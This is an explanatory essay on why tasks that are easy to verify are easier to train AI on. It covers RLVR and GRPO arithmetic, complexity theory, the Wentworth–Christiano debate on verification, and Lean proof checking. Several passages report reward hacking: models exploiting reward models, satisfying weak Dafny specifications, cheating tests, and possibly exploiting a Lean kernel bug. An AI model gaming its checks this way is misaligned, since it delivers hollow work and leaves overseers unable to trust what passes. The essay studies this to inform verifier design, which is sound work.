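# The asymmetry between generating and verifying solutions, and which research tasks AI can be trained on

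## Why tasks that are easy to check are easier to train on

Many problems take much more work to solve than to check. A crossword can take someone an hour to solve, but a friend can check the finished grid in a minute or two. Complexity theorists have studied this gap since the 1970s through the classes P and NP. The gap also matters for training AI, because one of the main ways to improve a language model is to let it attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method works only where somebody can supply the check.

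*Generation* means producing a candidate solution to a task, and *verification* means deciding whether a candidate is correct or good. A *verifier* is whatever makes that decision, such as a short program, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment, a person, or another trained model. The *asymmetry of verification* is the difference in effort between solving a task and checking a solution to it. If that asymmetry governs how well training works, AI should advance fastest in research fields where a machine can check a result in seconds, and slowest where a result takes years of trials or argument to settle.

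### Sudoku, sums and diets

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei sorted tasks by whether solving or checking them takes more work. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, because a solver has to try many digits against many constraints, while a checker only confirms that each row, column and box holds the digits one to nine. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, because the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again. Wei's examples of tasks that are harder to check include hypotheses about diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that is good for a population.

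How easy a task is to check depends on what counts as correct, so the same program can be easy to check by one standard and hard by another. Wei lists the code behind a site like Instagram as hard to write but easy to check, since any user can see whether the site works. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, put code among the hard-to-check tasks when the question is whether it is free of security holes, which can take a full audit to answer.

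Zeng and colleagues also measured an asymmetry by counting the tool calls that three open-weight language models made when answering questions and then when checking proposed answers. They gave the models a web-search tool and 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark Wei helped write, whose answers are hard to find but short to state. One question asks for a 1992 video game whose series meets several conditions, including that the first game appears in a famous book of records and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game requires searching through many candidates, while checking a proposed game requires looking up only a few facts. GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 calls to answer and 18.0 to check, Kimi K2 averaged 27.8 and 11.2, and Qwen3 averaged 32.4 and 11.3. On GAIA, a benchmark that requires less searching, the gap nearly disappeared for K2, which averaged 6.2 calls to answer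 and 5.8 to check.

These figures count calls per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Single attempts on BrowseComp succeeded only 8 to 19% of the time, so a correct answer took several times more searching than the averages suggest. Checking was also fallible, since the verifier returned only a confidence score, but it still improved accuracy more than extra attempts did, and with fewer calls. GLM-4.5 reached 35.7% accuracy when the most common of eight answers was used. Making another 24 attempts per question took about 560 more calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Checking the original eight answers instead took about 100 calls and raised accuracy to 45%.

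Whether a quick check exists can also depend on what the checker knows. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 language models as solvers and judges on nine sets of problems, and calculated how much accuracy would rise if a solver kept only the answers a judge approved. Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics gained most. Questions of fact gained less, because confirming a fact takes about the same knowledge as recalling it. Matrix multiplication also gained less. The paper attributes this to the lack of any shortcut for checking a product, which is not quite right. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that multiplying both sides by a random vector exposes most wrong products with far less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. But a language model that checks by redoing the multiplication does not benefit from this method.

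### One problem, eight attempts

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The established method scored a model's answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a simple function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

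The most widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A single mathematics question with a known numerical answer is enough to show how it works.

1. The model writes eight solutions. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A program pulls the final answer out of each solution and compares it with the stored one. Two match. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.
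3. The training code computes the mean reward, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433.
4. Each attempt gets an *advantage*: its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73. A failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
5. An optimizer adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of the two passing attempts becomes more probable and the text of the six failing attempts less probable, in proportion to those numbers.

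Training gives each attempt a single score, which doesn't identify the steps that helped. If a passing solution includes a pointless step, training reinforces that step too. This is tolerable because, over many thousands of attempts, the habits that lead to right answers appear in passing solutions more often than pointless steps do.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the size of the update from one problem equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the contrast between the passing and failing attempts. With k passes among G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts, that is 0.5 with four passes, 0.433 with two,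 0.331 with one and zero with none.

A group of G attempts at a problem is wasted, giving no training signal, if all of them succeed or all fail. If the model's success rate on the problem is p, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is about 10% at a success rate of 25%, 66% at 5%, and 92% at 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 real mathematics problems, using the recorded success rates of a small Llama model, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. Groups of 64 reduced this to 17%, but no number of attempts gives a signal on a problem the model never solves.

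Engineers therefore put considerable effort into finding problems of moderate difficulty. *ProRL Agent* (2026), which describes a system for training software agents, used eight attempts per problem and filtered out problems on which all eight passed or all eight failed. Filtering avoids the computation for the update, but by then the system has already run and checked the attempts.

### What the checks cost

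A modest run might make 1,000 updates to the model, with 64 problems per update and eight attempts per problem. At a tenth of a cent each, the 1,000 × 64 × 8 = 512,000 checks would cost only about $512. The table below compares different checks for the same run. The times and prices are assumed round numbers, and the last column assumes that all 512 checks in an update run in parallel and that the attempts take no time.

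| Check | Time per check | Price per check | Price of 512,000 checks | Shortest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program compares answers | 1 second | $0.001 | $512 | 17 minutes |
| Expert reads the work | 10 minutes | $10 | $5.1 million | 7 days |
| Laboratory test | 1 day | $100 | $51 million | 2.7 years |
| Trial of a diet | 5 years | $1 million | $512 billion | 5,000 years |

Parallel checking matters a lot even in the top row, where one computer doing the one-second checks in sequence would need about six days. But there is a limit to how much time it can save, because the 1,000 updates come one after another, and each should use attempts from the model that the previous update produced. An organization can hire more experts or buy more machines to do the 512 checks in an update at once, but it can run at most a few updates ahead of the verdicts.

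Real runs are often larger than this one. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million checks. A program compared mathematical answers with stored ones and ran competition code against prepared tests. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these tasks because it had found that the models being trained learn to exploit them during large runs.

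By late 2026 the scale had grown again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, described more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, or roughly 41 attempts finishing every second. Many were long software tasks. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. So about 30,000 attempts must have been under way at any moment, each agentic one in its own isolated copy of a computing environment. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the infrastructure for such environments, identifies such attempts and the regular evaluations as the stages that strain that infrastructure most. Reflection also kept updating the model while slow attempts were still running, so the text it learned from was on average five updates old. Methods like this help when results are delayed by an hour, but they would do little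 for a delay of five years.

The Beam figures also show that when checking is cheap, most of the money goes to generating attempts. Twelve minutes of a large model's work costs far more than comparing an answer or running a typical test suite, so once a check is cheap enough, making it cheaper hardly changes the cost of the run.

### Verifier's law

Wei condensed the idea into what he calls *verifier's law*. How easily people can train AI on a task, he writes, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means five properties:

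1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank the solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The arithmetic above explains why speed and scale matter. The list omits price, but checks that are fast and scalable are usually cheap too. Objective truth matters because a verifier has to implement some standard, and if experts disagree about the standard, training will push the model toward whichever one the programmer happened to choose.

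Low noise is probably the hardest to secure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong solution, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. By estimating how often each occurs, they could partly correct the training for both. This correction treats errors as accidental, but a model can learn during training to exploit them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software proves that a program meets a written specification. In an initial run, the share of attempts that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of that gain came from models learning to satisfy weak specifications without writing the intended program. After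 Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The proof software had made no mistakes in the first run; the noise came from the gap between what the specifications required and what their author wanted.

A continuous reward helps when none of the eight attempts is good. If the task is to fit 11 equal hexagons inside the smallest possible larger hexagon (an example Wei takes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system for searching with a scoring program), eight valid but mediocre packings still differ in size. The best of them gets a positive advantage, so training can proceed. Wei notes that most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, and suggests averaging over many examples to get a continuous score. That average measures how good a model is, but it doesn't help with a single hard problem on which every attempt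 scores zero.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes a similar view in his essay *Verifiability*. He writes that the computing of the 1980s automated jobs that people could specify as explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and typing. He argues that neural networks automate what people can verify, because training searches for a program that scores well on a stated objective. For an AI to practise a task, he says, the environment must be *resettable* (a new attempt can start from the same place), *efficient* (many attempts are possible) and *rewardable* (an automatic process can score each attempt).

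Unlike Wei's five properties, which all describe the check, resetting and efficiency describe the attempt. This difference matters for real-world tasks such as negotiation. A negotiator can tell quite easily whether a deal went through, but nobody can restore the other party to its earlier state of mind and try seven more openings. GRPO requires such repeated attempts because it compares attempts at the same problem from the same starting point.

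### Building a check in advance

How much easier a task is to check than to solve depends partly on preparation. Wei points out that a competition problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has the answer key, and a coding problem becomes quick to check once somebody has written tests that cover it well. Someone does this work once, and the result can be used to check every later attempt. In DeepSeek's run, each question came up about 1.6 times with 16 attempts each time, so each stored answer was used for about 26 checks.

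*Rethinking Verifiability*, a post on Yegon Kim's blog, distinguishes tasks that can be checked from the problem alone from tasks whose check relies on privileged information, which is available in training but not in use. Sudoku is of the first kind. As *RLVE* (2025) describes, its verifier just tests the constraints and needs no stored solution, so a program can also generate endless new puzzles. Competition problems are of the second kind, because without the answer key they are nearly as hard to check as to solve. An answer key can therefore train a model only on questions that someone has already answered, in the hope that the skill carries over to open ones. If a researcher's unsolved problem is of the Sudoku type, the check works on that problem directly.

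Test suites take more care to build than answer keys. For software tasks, Reflection's team took past changes to real code, rebuilt the project as it stood before each change, and required the tests to fail on the old version and pass on the new one. For command-line tasks, they ran a script that does nothing and a reference solution five times each. The script had to score zero every time, and the reference solution had to score full marks every time. AI agents then tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass the tests and correct ones that would fail them. The team kept nearly one million of several million tasks. During training, another model still inspected passing solutions to software and command-line tasks for signs of cheating, and the team updated that model's instructions as the model under training found new ways to cheat.

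Most work that people do comes without a ready-made way to check it. *Veritas* (2026) makes this observation about tasks collected from real-world use and presents a system for writing verifiers automatically. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the automatically written verifiers mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official ones more often accepted wrong ones. Accepting wrong solutions seems worse for training, because it rewards the model for repeating them.

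### What the law argues and what it asserts

Wei attributes his law to how networks are trained. When checks are fast, accurate and can run in parallel, he says, a network can take many update steps and get plenty of signal from each. He adds that quick iteration has made progress faster in the digital world than in the physical one. The worked example and the table support this. A check that takes five years makes this kind of training impractical, and a check that accepts bad work trains the model to produce bad work.

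Wei also offers as evidence that most AI benchmarks so far are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei remarks, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, and AI's record would look much the same whether or not verifiability made the difference.

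Wei gives no argument for the word "proportional", no unit for verifiability and no measure of how easy training is, so the claim can only mean that verifiability and ease of training tend to rise together. Even that requires the model to succeed some of the time already, as Bay and Yearick's formula shows. A computer can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number instantly and without error by multiplying them. But a model that guesses at the factors will fail every time, so 512,000 checks will all return zero. Two tasks with equally good verifiers can therefore differ completely in how trainable they are, depending on how often the model succeeds before training.

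Wei's prediction allows for this with the phrase "possible to solve", but the phrase also makes the prediction hard to disprove, because anyone can call a task impossible if it stays unsolved. In the same essay, Wei makes a narrower prediction that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. This version is easier to test because it sets a rough date. It also excludes factoring, where a near miss gets no credit.

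Wei and Karpathy both expect AI to lag on tasks that are hard to check, and describe the result as a "jagged" edge of ability. This lag does not follow from the training loop alone. RLVR cannot work directly on such tasks, but a model might improve at them in other ways. Karpathy names two: imitating human examples, which he calls weaker, and generalizing from the tasks the model did train on, which he only hopes will work. Neither essay measures how far skill carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

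## What complexity theory says about solving and checking

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require. It has an exact version of the idea that solutions to some problems are easier to check than to find. People often cite this version when they argue about what AI can learn or how humans could supervise AI, but it covers fewer cases than the popular version.

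### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theory deals mainly with *decision problems*, which are yes-or-no questions about an input, such as "does this list of integers contain a group that adds up to zero?" An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

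NP contains the decision problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check given a *certificate*, which is extra information such as a solution or a proof. A problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking program that accepts at least one polynomial-length certificate when the answer is yes and rejects every certificate when the answer is no.

For the list −7, −3, −2, 5, 8 the answer is yes, and the group −3, −2, 5 is a certificate because it sums to zero. Five integers form only 31 groups, so anyone can try them all. Forty integers form 2^40 − 1 groups, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tests a million a second would need almost 13 days to try them all. Checking one proposed group from the forty takes at most 39 additions and a check that its members are on the list.

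This comparison exaggerates the gap, because trying every group is a poor method. A better one splits the list into halves of 20, computes the roughly one million sums of each half, sorts them, and looks for a sum from each half that together make zero. A laptop can do that in seconds. With 80 integers, each half has 1.1 trillion sums, while checking an answer still takes at most 79 additions. When the integers are large, the work in every known method grows exponentially with the length of the list.

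Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. So a problem in NP has solutions that are easy to check, but it isn't necessarily hard to solve. Most complexity theorists believe that some NP problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

### A 270-digit number

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit challenge number. Weis found the factors on September 19, 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that Claude helped adapt open-source factoring software to run on graphics processors. The computation used up to 2,048 of them over ten days, and would have taken a single processor about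 30 years.

Checking the result takes one multiplication, which a computer finishes in far less than a second. Part of the check is easy to do by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and the product of those endings is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as the challenge number does. Many wrong pairs would also pass this partial test, so only the full multiplication confirms the factors. Even someone who distrusts both Weis and Claude can rely on it, because the check does not depend on where the factors came from.

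Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In November 2026, rumors spread that an AI laboratory had found a polynomial-time factoring method. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) that the paper at the center of the panic did not concern RSA. Anyone who had such a method could prove it by publishing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number that nobody is known to have factored. Checking the factors would still take a single multiplication, but finding them would take less computation than it does now. So the size of the asymmetry between solving and checking can depend on which algorithms people have found.

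### Showing that nothing is wrong

If no group in the list of 40 integers adds up to zero, it is much less clear what would prove it. A table of all 1.1 trillion sums would, but checking it would take as long as producing it. The class *co-NP* contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Does every group have a nonzero sum?" is in co-NP because a single group that adds up to zero proves the answer is no. Most theorists believe that some co-NP problems have no short certificates for their "yes" answers, but this is also unproved.

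Claims about software divide in the same way. Someone who says a program has a flaw can supply an input that triggers it, and anyone can check by running the program on that input. Saying the program has no flaw is a claim about every input. If the program reads a single 64-bit number, there are about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

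Some claims of this kind have short certificates. For example, the factorization 221 = 13 × 17, with both factors prime, proves that 221 has no prime factor below 10. A programmer can also write code together with a proof that it meets a specification, as in Tan's Dafny experiments. The proof is a certificate, but somebody has to find it, and a flawless program may have no short proof. The problem is harder still if programs can run for any length of time, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever does something wrong.

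### Wentworth, Christiano and the program that halts

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used a problem of this harder kind to argue that verification is not easier than generation in general. He wrote that people get the opposite impression from NP, which contains only problems that are easy to check. In his view, they should conclude only that checking is easier than solving *among problems where checking is easy*, which is much less impressive. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is trivial, since the program can just print one word and end. Verification means deciding whether a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

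The writer in this example can choose the simplest program that halts, while the checker has to handle any program. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that people who delegate work don't have to judge every possible case, as the checker does. He compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can make a 12-inch pile. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the employer can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. They can reject it without settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

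I think this answers the halting example as far as delegation goes, because a customer only has to recognize some good solutions. Many websites already work this way. They can't easily tell whether a stranger's HTML is harmless, so they accept only a simpler format that is easier to make safe. A customer who follows this policy turns away good work that is hard to check, and the policy is useless if all good work on a task is hard to check.

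Wentworth replied that the real difficulty is an adversary, possibly an implicit one, that looks for submissions that fool the checker. The checker therefore has to be right about every submission it might receive. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation.

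The adversary can be a training process with no intentions. Reinforcement learning favors whatever the verifier accepts, as when Tan's models exploited weak specifications. A check that works well on honest attempts can therefore get worse once models are trained against it. Whether a "meaningful chance" of catching bad work is enough also depends on how much damage one missed case can do.

Christiano agreed that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because a defender has to examine everything to rule out a flaw that an attacker could hide in one place. He proposed having AI systems look for flaws, since a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to check even when the flaw is hard to find. This replaces the question of whether the software is free of flaws with a series of questions that have short certificates.

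The remedy would fail if there were flaws that people could not recognize even after someone pointed them out. Christiano asked for an example. Wentworth replied that the lack of known examples was very weak evidence against such flaws, because people would mostly fail to notice them, and he pointed to the unreliability of juries. Christiano answered that researchers can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognize, and that in software they can settle a disputed flaw by carrying out the attack. He added that he had looked at results from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behavior, and that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

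On software, Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange, because an attack either works or doesn't. But a few contest entries are weak evidence about what a very capable AI could hide. As another commenter noted, repeatedly finding and fixing flaws never establishes that none are left. If a strong search finds no flaws, that is some evidence of safety, and a better search provides more.

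Other commenters objected that the writer in Wentworth's example should also have to supply a proof that the program halts. A computer could then check the proof step by step, and the customer could reject any proof that is too long. One commenter argued more formally that, for any yes-or-no problem, checking never has to be harder than solving if people can choose what counts as a proof, because the checker can always run the solver.

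This makes checking easier than solving again by changing what the writer has to deliver, but it doesn't help someone who receives only the program. The number RSA-896 shows how much the missing part can matter. RSA Laboratories, which set the challenge, only had to choose two large primes and multiply them to be sure that the product had exactly two prime factors. Without those factors, other people needed years of processor time to confirm this.

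### Debate between two AIs

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed turning the search for flaws into a contest. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. Suppose one says that a program is secure. The judge cannot test every input, but the opponent can name one that it claims will break the program. If the first debater replies that a certain line of code handles that input safely, the opponent can attack that line. The judge follows one path through the argument and only has to decide the small question at the end.

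The theoretical model is an *interactive proof*, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. NP is the simplest case, where the prover sends one certificate and the checker reads it. Irving and colleagues showed that if two debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes all of NP and co-NP, as well as many questions about who wins a game, where a claim has the form "I have a move such that, whatever you reply, I have another move", and so on to the end of the game. Two perfect players need to show the judge only one line of play, whereas writing out every line would take far too long.

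The paper also reports a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy was 59.4% without debate and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. But the theoretical guarantee depends on perfect play. If the opponent overlooks the one flaw in an insecure program, the wrong side wins. The judge must also be able to settle the last question, which may be impossible without an experiment if the debate is about a drug or a diet.

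### Where the analogy fails as a guide to training

A model can't necessarily learn to solve a problem in NP just because its solutions are easy to check. Cryptographic hash functions are a counterexample. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Reversing it means finding a text that produces a given set of bits. Checking a proposed text only requires computing its hash and comparing the bits, which is fast, exact and easy to run in parallel. But a guess succeeds about once in 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits. The 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's training run would all have failed, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

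Partial credit would not help either. Changing one letter of the text changes about half of the 256 bits, so a guess that gets 140 bits right is no nearer to the answer than one that gets 128. If the task required only the first ten bits to match, about one guess in 1,024 would pass, but only by luck, and reinforcing it would not help with the next puzzle. For training to work, successful attempts also need to share something the model can learn.

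A verifier is very valuable when a model succeeds occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compares this to NP, because the solution is somewhere in the model's output but a verifier is needed to find it. Taking the most common answer does not work, because a plausible wrong answer may appear more often than the right one.

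Long addition is a counterexample to the analogy in the opposite direction, because it has no asymmetry but is easy to train on. A short program can generate a million pairs of numbers, compute their sums in advance, and compare the model's answers with them. Training depends on how much work the trainer must do to check an answer, and that can be tiny even when checking is no easier than solving.

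The trainer can also build a problem from its answer. Nobody knows a fast way to tell from a large number alone whether it has exactly two prime factors, but a trainer who made the number by multiplying primes already knows how many it has. This does not help with numbers from other sources.

P and NP also match training tasks poorly because they describe how work grows with the size of the input and classify a problem by its hardest cases. A training set contains problems of particular sizes from particular sources, which may be much easier than the hardest cases. Engineers routinely solve logical formulas with many thousands of variables, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP. Conversely, an algorithm whose running time grows as n^100 is polynomial but too slow to use in practice.

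### Why Sudoku gained more than matrix multiplication

Lu and colleagues used complexity theory to explain one of their results, so their experiment is a useful test of the analogy. Their models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. A judge saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". To determine whether the answer was actually correct, a program applied the puzzle's rules for Sudoku and 3SAT, and compared the answer with a stored product for matrix multiplication.

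They define *verifier gain* as the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy, where precision is the share of approved answers that are right. Suppose a solver gets 40 of 100 answers right, and a judge approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge approves 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its precision is 75% and the gain is 35 percentage points. If it approved 80% of the wrong answers, it would approve 48 of them, and the gain would fall to about 3 points. A judge that approves everything always has a gain of zero, but its verdicts are 95% accurate if the solver is right 95% of the time, so a judge's accuracy can be misleading.

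Verifier gain describes what would happen if the solver could keep trying until the judge approved an answer. In a test of 144 pairs of solvers and judges, pairs with a higher calculated gain tended to improve more even with a limit of ten attempts per problem.

Solving a 3SAT problem means assigning true or false to each variable in a formula so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause lists three conditions, and meeting any one of them satisfies it. Verification helped more on 3SAT and Sudoku than on matrix multiplication. According to the paper, this is because Sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check.

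But the problems in the experiment were so small that differences in how work grows with size can hardly explain the results. The 3SAT formulas had two to eight variables, so there were at most 256 combinations to try. In the paper's sample formula, setting one variable to true satisfies all six clauses. The Sudoku grids had only 12 blank cells out of 81. The matrices were four by four, so even Freivalds's random-vector check would take 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for redoing the product.

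A more likely explanation is that judging resembled solving for matrix products but not for Sudoku or 3SAT. A judge can reject a Sudoku grid or a 3SAT answer after finding one repeated digit or unsatisfied clause, and looking for these is simpler than solving the puzzle. A judge of a matrix product has to redo the arithmetic and may make the same mistakes as the solver. The study didn't test this explanation directly, but some of its other results fit. Models gained least from judging their own answers, and judges approved more wrong answers when their own answers were more similar to the solver's.

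In the two Qwen model families that the team compared, training for reasoning made the models better at solving problems but also made them approve more of their own mistakes. The paper suggests that strong models get little from a separate round of self-checking because they already check as they solve. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, but in 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

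In the definition of NP, the checker is a program that never makes mistakes, so the definition can't be used to judge how far to trust a checker that does, or one that tends to make the same mistakes as the solver.

### Claims about the world

A certificate in complexity theory is a string of symbols that a checker can verify by computation alone. Claims about the world don't have certificates of this kind. A researcher who says that a diet lengthens life can provide data from a trial, and a program can confirm that the statistics follow from the data, but invented data could pass the same test. To find out whether the data are accurate, someone has to observe the participants or trust someone who did.

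Majumdar tries to extend the complexity classes to tasks like these. He defines the *reliability ceiling* of a task as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the correct output Y that the input X removes. If the ceiling is 1, as for arithmetic or formal proofs, he calls the task "fully verifiable" and matches it with P. If extra information could remove the remaining uncertainty, as more tests can for a medical diagnosis, he calls the task "ideally verifiable" and matches it with NP, treating the missing information as the certificate. He calls tasks such as creative writing "unverifiable", because what counts as correct depends on the reader. He proves that no fixed verifier can be right for every reader on such tasks, since its only inputs are the question and the answer, so it gives every reader the same verdict.

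Majumdar warns that these matches are not formal equivalences, because an input can determine an output that is very hard to compute. For example, a number completely determines its prime factors, but nobody has published a polynomial-time way to find them.

A more fundamental difference from NP is that some questions don't contain enough information to find the answer. A computer can in principle find any NP certificate from the question alone by trying every possible string until one passes, which for 40 integers means checking at most 1.1 trillion groups. But no amount of computation on a patient's description of their symptoms will produce the result of a blood test that nobody has taken.

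## Mathematical proofs checked by computer and by readers

A complete mathematical proof contains everything a checker needs, but checking it can still take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*, twelve referees at the journal *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on the proof and then said they were 99% sure it was correct. In 2003 Hales started a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014.

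### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. AI systems mostly use one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft. Lean treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as an item of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a program uses its data correctly.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the small example of proving that if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair (p, q), where p is a proof of P and q is a proof of Q. A proof of the theorem is a function that takes (p, q) and returns (q, p). Lean checks that the first item returned proves Q and the second proves P. It would reject a function that returned (p, q), because p proves P where a proof of Q is needed.

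People rarely write such functions by hand. They type commands called *tactics*, for example to simplify an expression or argue by induction, and a large program turns these commands into the function. That program may contain mistakes, but a much smaller one, the *kernel*, then checks every inference in the finished function. An author could still cheat by leaving a gap or adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Lean marks gaps with the word "sorry" and can list the axioms behind any proof, so a script can catch both. If the kernel works properly, an accepted proof establishes the statement as written, however the author found it.

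Lean has had bugs. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed a very short "proof" of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but a model trained against the faulty version might have learned to exploit it. The usual safeguard is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Two newer checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

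### How AlphaProof learned from the checker

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built in 2024, is old for this field, but Hubert and colleagues describe its training in unusual detail. They began by training a network of 3 billion parameters on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

Reinforcement learning also needed a large supply of problems, and few existed in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing many versions of each and about 80 million statements in total. The translations were often wrong. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model's first translation was right 60% of the time.

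These errors did surprisingly little harm, because AlphaProof could learn from false statements as well as true ones. Suppose the original problem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, and the translation omits "positive". The new statement is false, since a = 0 and b = c = 1 is a solution. AlphaProof can disprove it, and Lean can check the disproof. Training then repeated the following steps:

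1. A scheduler picked a statement and asked at random for a proof or a disproof. It favored statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time.
2. The network read the known facts and remaining goals, suggested tactics, and estimated how many steps were left.
3. Lean ran each tactic and rejected invalid ones, while a search program explored the most promising results. If a tactic split the problem into several goals, the search had to prove them all, and it concentrated on the one that looked hardest.
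4. When no goals remained, Lean checked the whole proof again from the beginning.
5. The network trained on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with some of the human examples.

Each tactic lowered a proof's score by one point, so a proof with ten tactics scored −10. If a proof had several branches, only the longest counted. This method discarded failed attempts, whereas GRPO makes them less probable.

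The main training run, in which the system learned to prove statements, used about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is a day of computation on one of Google's AI chips). Translating the problems into statements for the checker used more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

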